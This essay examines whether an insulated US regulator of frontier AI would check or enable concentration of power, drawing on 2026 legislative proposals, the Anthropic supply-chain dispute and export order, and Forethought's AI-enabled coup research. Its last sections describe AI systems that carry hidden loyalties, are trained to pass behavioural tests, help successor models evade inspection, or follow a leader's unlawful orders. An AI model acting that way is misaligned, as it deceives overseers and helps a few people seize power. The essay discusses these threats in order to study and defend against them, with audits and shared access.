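# Whether an Insulated AI Regulator Checks or Enables Concentration of Power

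## What an insulated AI regulator is and what is in dispute

An insulated AI regulator is a public body that can approve, restrict or halt advanced AI, and whose heads the government of the day cannot dismiss or direct at will. The idea is based on older American bodies such as the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Such a regulator would oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of developers build. Since 2023, lawmakers and scholars in the United States have proposed regulators of this kind with very different powers and degrees of protection. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

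The dispute is about concentration of power, in which a small group gains control over political or economic decisions that others can no longer contest or reverse. Supporters argue that an insulated regulator would stop presidents and company heads from using AI to entrench themselves. Critics say the regulator would itself gain power, because it would decide who may use advanced AI while answering to few people, and that it may come to serve an industry or a party.

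### The parts of insulation

Insulation means the legal and practical arrangements that keep a regulator's decisions out of the hands of a given outsider. Five arrangements do most of the work in American agencies:

- Fixed and staggered terms give each member a set number of years and end in different years, so that a new president cannot fill every seat at once.
- For-cause protection allows an official's removal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, not for policy disagreement.
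- Limits on party membership cap the number of seats that members of one party may hold.
- Own funding lets a regulator pay its staff from fees or other income instead of the yearly budget that Congress and the president negotiate.
- Own power to sue lets a regulator take a company to court with its own lawyers, without waiting for the Justice Department to agree.

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission five members with staggered terms, for-cause protection and a cap of three members from any one party. These safeguards have gaps. Commissioner David Wright's term expired on 30 June 2025. S&P Global (2025) reported that, unlike members of some other independent agencies, he could not stay on after his term ended, so any delay in reappointing him meant a vacancy. The party cap limits whom a president may appoint but does not restrict removals. Energy Central counted two Republicans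 and two Democrats on the commission after President Trump fired a fifth member, Christopher Hanson, that June.

De facto independence is how far a regulator decides without outside direction in practice, which can differ from what its statute says. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the White House had fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), given some of the commission's authority to the Department of Energy and required the commission to submit all draft rules to the White House for review. The commissioners' legal protection from dismissal ended four months later, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) now classes the commission as a normal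 executive agency.

Protecting the agency's heads may not be enough. Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, argues for "a strong, expert, insulated regulator" and also worries about its staff. He points to a February 2026 federal personnel rule, now being challenged in court, that lets the administration strip 50,000 career officials of their protection from firing. Under that rule, he writes, a technical employee who found a favoured company's model unsafe could be fired for saying so.

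### Insulated from whom

A regulator can be insulated from one outside group but open to influence from another. Terms of office, removal rules and caps on members from any one party mainly protect it from the executive, meaning the president or government and the departments they direct. Protecting it from industry instead requires conflict-of-interest rules, limits on officials' later jobs with the companies they oversaw, and staff skilled enough to check companies' claims.

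AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* says the commission's original design shielded it from both political and industry influence. Congress set up the Federal Communications Commission outside the cabinet departments, but Tom Wheeler, who chaired it from 2013 to 2017, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that its spectrum licences had come to protect the businesses that held them. That is one former chairman's judgement, but it fits a broader problem with company fees, which free a regulator from the president's budget but tie it to the prosperity of the companies that pay.

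Voters influence a regulator mostly through the president and Congress they elect, so insulating it from the president tends to insulate it from the last election's result too. Mukunda sees this as a benefit because, he argues, companies can plan around rules they dislike but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim. Someone worried about unaccountable officials will see it as a drawback. This insulation is never total, since Congress can rewrite the statute and courts can review the regulator's decisions. A regulator can also be insulated from the executive without being insulated from voters. For example, several American states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity companies, and the governor cannot simply replace them.

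### The powers a regulator might hold

Insulation matters more as a regulator's powers grow. The weakest power is to demand information, such as safety plans, test results and accident reports. Testing goes further, because the regulator examines a system itself or has someone else examine it instead of relying on the developer's word. A power to fine lets the regulator penalize disobedience. Licensing forbids an activity until the regulator approves it, and a power to halt lets the regulator stop a system already in training or in use.

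Licensing and halting both give a regulator gatekeeping power, the authority to decide who may train, release or use advanced AI, and on what conditions. Under licensing, developers must wait for permission, so a regulator that does nothing blocks all of them. If the regulator can only halt, developers can proceed until it acts. Halting is harsher on any single company, but licensing affects every company that wants to enter the field, so the two can be ranked only roughly.

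A body can hold the strongest of these powers without any insulation. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The president can fire the department's secretary at will. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a cabinet department with authority to approve and disable models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The president could also fire the head of that department at will.

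### How little direct experience exists

Hardly anyone has tried to combine strong powers over AI with insulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules and institutions of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, as of 30 July 2026. It counts 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Only 31 were created because of AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Most of the others were ministries and regulators of particular sectors, such as finance.

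Five of the nine have no enforcement powers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no statutory mandate and tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues found enforcement powers in four of all 31 AI-specific bodies: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Even the AI Office is a poor test of insulation, because it belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

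The survey excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, and it records the powers that bodies hold on paper but not their staff, budgets or skill. Among the provisions it counts on assessing large-scale AI risks, 21 cover cyber risks and only five cover concentration of power. Few governments seem to have asked any regulator yet to look for the danger that concerns both sides of this debate.

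### From the 2023 hearing to the AI Regulatory Commission

The American proposal began at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test systems before release and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The senators also asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve a particular group, such as an industry, a party or a profession, instead of the public.

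Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He accepted a new agency and binding standards but rejected licences, because they shut out everyone without one. He wrote that licences at the communications commission had created economic power, which their holders then turned into political power.

In this period, the case for a separate agency rested largely on competence. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, listed concentrated expertise, speed, and fewer gaps between departments as the three advantages of a standalone agency, but not protection from the president.

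Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, revived the proposal in a post on 10 September 2026. Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", certification of models before release, and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that a departing Anthropic researcher's warning had alarmed Congress that week. At the end of the month Khanna announced plans for a bill, which Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, calls the Human Control Over AI Act. Auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to the new agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

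Khanna's two models do not show how insulated his agency would be. The Federal Aviation Administration has long been part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made the nuclear commission independent, but it had lost its legal protection by the time Khanna wrote.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) addressed this problem openly a day later in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. He proposed a five-member commission and saw a good argument, in principle, for making it independent, though he noted counterarguments. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress still has the constitutional authority to make it independent. As a substitute, he suggested that the president might publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but he thought it could still be important.

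Sunstein thinks the commission should be able to investigate, require periodic reports from AI companies, make rules, impose civil penalties subject to court review, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He says it is "not clear" whether the commission should license AI or whether the companies should pay for it, and he calls all of his notes preliminary and tentative. Under his proposal, the commission could stop a dangerous system in an emergency even if developers did not need its permission first.

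Other Democrats want to go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal's October 2026 framework, not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold federal charters. A new authority funded by charter fees would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide on larger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

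The president opposes any such law. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Rob Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

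### The two arguments

Three parties might end up holding concentrated power. The executive already commands the police, the armed forces and the civil service, and could use AI to run them with fewer people's cooperation. Company heads control a new system before anyone outside the company can use it. That can give them exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems, or use them without safeguards. The third party is the regulator itself, along with whoever manages to steer it. Alliances are also possible, for instance between a president and a favoured company.

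The case for an insulated regulator, here called the check argument, runs as follows:

1. Control of frontier AI can help a small group to take or keep power that others cannot contest.
2. The executive and company heads are well placed to gain such control, and existing checks may not stop them.
3. A regulator with strong enough powers can detect and prevent this use of AI.
4. The regulator will act against the executive or company heads only if neither can dismiss, defund or direct it.
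5. Legislators can build insulation that holds when a president or an industry pushes against it.

Conclusion: an insulated regulator makes concentration of power less likely.

The case against, here called the gatekeeper argument, starts from nearly the same place:

1. Access to frontier AI is a source of political and economic power.
2. A regulator that can license or halt frontier AI decides who has access, and its restrictions can leave a few people with exclusive access.
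3. Insulation removes ordinary means by which voters and elected officials correct a regulator that misuses its powers.
4. Industries, professions and parties have strong reasons to capture such a regulator, and some can succeed.
5. The protections that keep a president out then keep the captors in.

Conclusion: an insulated regulator makes concentration of power more likely.

Both arguments depend on the premise that AI confers unusual power, so a reader who doubts that has little reason to accept either. They also share an account of what insulation does, but differ on who is more dangerous when left unrestrained.

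How far the two arguments conflict depends on the regulator's powers. A body that could only demand reports and impose fines would not control anyone's access, so the gatekeeper argument would barely apply to it. But it might also be too weak to stop a determined president, which would undercut the check argument. Sunstein's commission falls somewhere in between, since it could issue emergency orders but perhaps not licences.

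Whether an insulated regulator concentrates power also depends on the alternative. Without any regulator, company heads decide who uses their systems. Under a bill like Lieu's, a department that answers to the president can shut those systems down. An insulated regulator could therefore concentrate power if the alternative is that many people have access to advanced AI, and disperse it if the alternative is that the president alone can cut off that access.

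## What happened when the US executive controlled access to AI directly in 2026

In 2026 the US executive twice used existing powers to cut off access to models from Anthropic, the leading AI company that develops Claude. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute reached a crisis in February. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. Neither department had to go through an AI regulator. The two cases therefore test the check argument's premise that existing checks may not stop the executive from gaining control of frontier AI.

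### The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly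 offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had other vendors and would never let them hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

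The executive's response the next day went well beyond ending a contract:

- President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.
- Hegseth told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
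- Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal decision on 3 March.

The designation relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers supply chain risks in federal purchasing. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban on dealings with military contractors.

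Agencies obeyed Trump's post within days, including some that Congress had set up outside the cabinet departments. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model and called its use "strictly prohibited". The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off its website. Neither commission was acting under *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court had not yet decided. Formal separation from the cabinet made no visible difference in this case, though a commission that gives way on a minor matter like software might still resist over a reactor licence.

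More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. An executive that can threaten losses on this scale can discipline a developer without any power to license AI.

### How the courts divided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the president's directive, the contractor ban and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Her ruling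 left the department free to stop buying Claude, and she rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view of the designation under the 2018 act and refused to suspend it on 8 April, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

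On 25 September the same court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the act to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean it to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

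This second ruling matters beyond Anthropic because the majority did not require hostile intent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Because the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, contractors must meanwhile treat the designation as in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

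Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

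### Security measure or retaliation

The government has a security case even if Anthropic is not a saboteur, because commanders need to know that a system will work when needed, and a supplier that can withhold or alter it creates a risk whatever its motives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this argument and adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Katsas similarly wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model.

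This fear had some basis. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Someone worried about company heads holding too much power has reason to sympathize with the department, because Amodei was unelected and was setting limits on what an elected government's armed forces could do with a tool they had bought.

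The evidence of retaliation comes mostly from the government's own conduct. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced it. The department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later began working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Hegseth had also threatened earlier to declare the company essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it endangered national security.

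The government's account of the danger also shifted. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The company then submitted evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. By the summer the government was relying on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version before delivering it.

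MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the D.C. Circuit that this sequence was "the hallmark of pretext". Pretext and a real concern can coexist, though, and several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish them. For example, a risk assessment from before the dispute would support the government. Apart from one contractor's preliminary report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the claimed risks, the government's supporting documents all date from 2 March or later.

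The government says it would have reached the same conclusion had Anthropic refused its terms in silence. The best test of that claim would be its treatment of another supplier that silently refused, but Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised such concerns, so no comparison exists. The government's argument would also be stronger if tests showed that the military's own version of Claude refused lawful orders. In the California case, the government relied instead on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model.

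The breadth of the response is the most informative evidence of the government's motive. A department that fears a weapon might fail needs to remove Claude from its weapons, but it doesn't need the Treasury to stop using Claude or a boot supplier to stop using it for bookkeeping. The exclusion from defence systems therefore has a plausible security reason, even if anger also played a part, while the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott look much more like punishment. On this reading, the two courts conflict less than their results suggest, because only the California court ruled on the broader measures. They do disagree directly about whether Anthropic's public criticism drove the decision to designate it.

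### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second intervention was quicker and left much less of a record. According to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his order on a Friday evening in mid-June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had spent the previous two months on a limited release and had briefed the government. Lutnick used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide. In practice, this forced Anthropic to shut the models off for everyone.

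The order's stated reason was national security, but Anthropic said it gave no details of the concern. A large group of cybersecurity experts objected that the order had damaged defensive work without a compelling justification. The worry was still reasonable, because models that are good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic itself had decided in April that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and had given it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

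The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, Sol. OpenAI made major changes to the model at the government's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg News report. Both companies protested that the measures were excessive for the safety problems. The government lifted both sets of restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Gadinis writes that Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July, only after the federal government had approved it. The executive therefore exercised something close to gatekeeping power, even though Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

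Retaliation is harder to establish here than in the defence case. Wilf-Townsend is troubled that the government published no standards and seemed to focus on one company when its competitors might have been in a similar position. But the pressure on OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, not only about a company they disliked. Officials still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before it released its model and Anthropic an order after it had released its own. Test results for both companies' models, and the date officials first saw them, would show whether the danger differed too. The government has not disclosed the evidence behind its order.

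### Presidential regulation

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, the two scholars consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. An agency making an ordinary rule publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons that a court can review. A president who acts through an order to one company or a telephone call can skip these steps.

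The June episode closely fits the description. Outsiders could not compare the order with any published standard, and because the episode ended in private talks, the next company learned little about what the government would tolerate. The charge of weak accountability is less clear-cut because voters choose the president, but they can hardly judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

Instability is a problem even for people who like a particular president's policy. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives the example of President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in his first week back in office. An executive that was hard on Anthropic this year could be generous to it, or to one of its rivals, the next. This uncertainty gives companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever is president. Wilf-Townsend fears that the frontier may come to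 consist of a few national champions that trade favours with the executive. He borrows the economist Luigi Zingales's phrase for this, the "Medici vicious circle". Companies use market power to gain political power, then use political power to gain more market power.

The supply chain designation is a less pure case of direct executive control, because Congress had attached procedures to it. Under § 3252, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth asserted the finding but described no alternatives. The statute did not stop him from acting first and giving reasons later, but it gave a judge specific requirements to enforce. The company affected by the June order had to negotiate instead.

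### Arrangements since July

Complaints about the June restrictions led to talk of a more regular system. In July Bloomberg reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new regulator would report to the same commission. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both technology companies that found the White House inconsistent and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks.

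Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in an essay that Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The plan seems to have changed by mid-September, since Gadinis describes a Treasury proposal for a body that would report to a Treasury official. He also mentions a plan by John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, for an office that could block a model's release.

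The proposed regulator would have little insulation from the executive, although Bloomberg's sources called it independent. It might be somewhat independent of the companies, and its staff might not be government employees. But the president could dismiss the officials supervising it, whether they sat at the Treasury or, since *Slaughter*, at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis thinks this accurately describes how any new federal agency would work, and would prefer independent auditors applying a written standard. A democratic argument for Trump's position is that the public can vote out a president who uses AI badly. That argument assumes elections will remain fair, which people who fear an AI-assisted seizure of power doubt.

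The autumn's developments left the president's control intact. The White House's 29 September accord with AI companies is voluntary, and the new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton is part of the executive branch. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, to be independent, but *Slaughter* concerned the president's removal of one of its commissioners.

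### What an insulated regulator would have prevented

Suppose Congress had created an insulated AI regulator in 2025, with power to test and halt frontier models, but left government purchasing and export controls with the president. Trump could still have told agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth could still have excluded it from defence systems, because both decisions concern what the government buys. The regulator might have published its own finding on whether Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery. That finding could have embarrassed the defence department sooner, but the department would not have been bound by it. The department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it for use, and this did not prevent the designation.

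The boycott by military contractors had no legal basis, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended it after 27 days. It still did some damage, as one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. An AI regulator would have had no obvious authority over the matter and would probably have had no part in the lawsuit. This episode therefore only partly supports the argument that an insulated regulator checks concentration of power. Officials whom the president could not dismiss did restrain him, but they were judges on an existing court.

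It is less clear whether an insulated regulator would have prevented the June order. The president would still have controlled exports, so Lutnick could have issued the order anyway. But if the regulator had already tested and approved Fable 5, Lutnick would have faced public pressure to explain what his department knew that the regulator did not. Wilf-Townsend expects independent testing to leave less room for politically motivated decisions in this way. Congress could go further and give the regulator sole authority to stop a model's release within the United States. Even that might not have been enough in June, because the order formally covered only foreign nationals, yet Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic would also have needed a practical way to serve Americans without serving foreign nationals.

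The pressure on OpenAI is the act a regulator would have been most likely to weaken. A company with official approval has a reason to refuse an informal request, and the White House would have found it harder to claim that nobody else was checking the model. But a company that wants government contracts and favourable export decisions may comply anyway.

An insulated regulator also might not have given users more access. Anthropic had recently judged a system too dangerous to release widely, so a cautious commission might have kept Fable 5 off the market for months instead of weeks. If the commission's statute had required published criteria and allowed appeals, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to prove.

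By this analysis, such a regulator would not have blocked any of the 2026 actions, although it might have softened the two in June. Stopping them would have required limiting the president's purchasing and export powers, for example with a rule that a supplier's public criticism can never count as evidence of risk. Moving national security reviews to an outside body would go further, but Wilf-Townsend, who wants more insulation from the president, considers that unlikely and unwise.

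## How an independent regulator could stop leaders from seizing power with AI

The argument that an insulated regulator would check power is mainly about a leader who uses AI to take or keep power unlawfully, which is a worse threat than the 2026 disputes over Anthropic. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start by observing that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do all this work would no longer need their cooperation.

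In an executive coup, someone who already holds office removes the checks on their power one at a time. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example. He considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive ones, and he expects AI to weaken their defences against both.

The threat depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. The three authors wrote in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%. He called the figure "very made up" but wondered whether it should be higher, since either a president or a company head might attempt a coup.

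### AI workforces loyal to one leader

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that prioritize his directives and barely check whether they are legal. Officials resign in protest, but he continues and the courts let him. In another, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then follow some illegal orders, even though their designers never intended to help with a coup.

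To catch this early, a regulator would need to see each system's model specification, the written guidelines for its behavior that developers train it to follow. It would also need to know who can give the system orders, and how the system responds in tests when a leader's orders conflict with the law. The regulator could then block deployment until the system reliably refuses unlawful orders, or require several officials to approve any large operation. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

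The person demanding obedience in these scenarios is usually the head of state, who can often fire the regulator too. A president who had pressed on through a wave of resignations would hardly hesitate to replace the regulator, so protection from dismissal matters a great deal. But that protection helps only if the law gives the regulator a rule to enforce. In an AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that current law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions. An independent regulator could publicize such a design but could not forbid it unless Congress had passed a stricter standard.

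### Loyalties hidden inside a system

An AI system could also appear to serve its users while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to arrange this. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build the same loyalty into the generation after that. The government and the armed forces might eventually buy these systems.

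Researchers have built models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover. Adding a secret loyalty to a major product also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The paper predicts that automated research will remove this second obstacle, because the people who might notice would no longer be doing the work. Detection methods will improve too, and the paper does not claim that hiding a loyalty must always be easier than finding one.

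A regulator could not rely on behavioral tests alone, because the developer could have trained the system to pass them. One recommended safeguard is an "alignment audit", which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history. They would also have to start long before the military buys an AI system, because a compromised system inside the company could help its successors pass later inspections.

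If an audit raised suspicions, the regulator could halt the model's use and order changes in how the company works. For example, it could require different teams to control different stages of development, or several people to review all the code. It could also require the company to take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several safe places, so that anyone could tell if someone had altered the model later.

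A company head can dismiss internal safety staff or hire a more agreeable private auditor, but cannot dismiss a public regulator. Any government agency with the right legal powers would have this advantage, even one whose head the president can fire at will. Insulation from the president matters if an AI system is secretly loyal to the president or one of his allies.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

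Access to the best AI could narrow in two ways, according to Forethought. The number of leading developers may shrink because costs are rising, because the first company to automate its research may pull far ahead, or because a government merges the companies' projects. Fewer people within each developer may also have access. Companies are likely to restrict their own staff's access to dangerous capabilities, while chief executives demand unrestricted use to be more productive and heads of state demand it for national security. Someone with sole access could use it to outmanoeuvre political opponents and to insert hidden loyalties that nobody else has the tools to find.

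A regulator would therefore have to know what companies' unreleased models can do, who is using them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. When the paper was written, companies had no duty to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

The most useful order in this case may be to share a system instead of stopping it. If a regulator blocks a model's release but lets the company keep using it, the company's leaders are left with exclusive access. The authors would match the sharing to the danger:

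- AI that is good at political strategy should generally be available to everyone.
- Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems.
- Capabilities for AI research should go to employees and auditors, so that they can look for hidden loyalties.
- Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several public bodies should oversee their development and use.

If sharing access to an AI system is too risky, several trusted parties should at least receive records of how it is used, and the regulator's own access would need similar limits. An order to share access takes an advantage away from a powerful person, who can plausibly object that sharing would endanger secrets. A regulator who owes their job to that person has a strong reason to accept the excuse.

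### Presidents and company heads as suspects

In an interview with AXRP, Davidson said that few effective checks constrain company heads in practice. He also saw no explicit check to stop the executive from demanding AI without safeguards, and he expected companies to be in a weak position to refuse. Brookings describes AI decisions as concentrated among a handful of people who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders.

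A president and a company head would resist a regulator differently. A president can fire the regulator's head unless the law allows removal only for cause and the courts uphold that law. A president can also classify information or claim emergency powers. A company head has to rely on hiding information, lobbying, hiring away the regulator's experts or moving faster than they can follow, and for-cause protection doesn't prevent any of these.

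*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so. This is a good argument for insulating the regulator from the president. An agency under the president's control could restrain company heads, but it would also give the president inside knowledge of every leading model and a way to pressure every developer. Insulation works less well if the president and a company head are allies, since the company head can then ask the president to use his powers on the company's behalf.

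### How far Forethought's remedies support a single regulator

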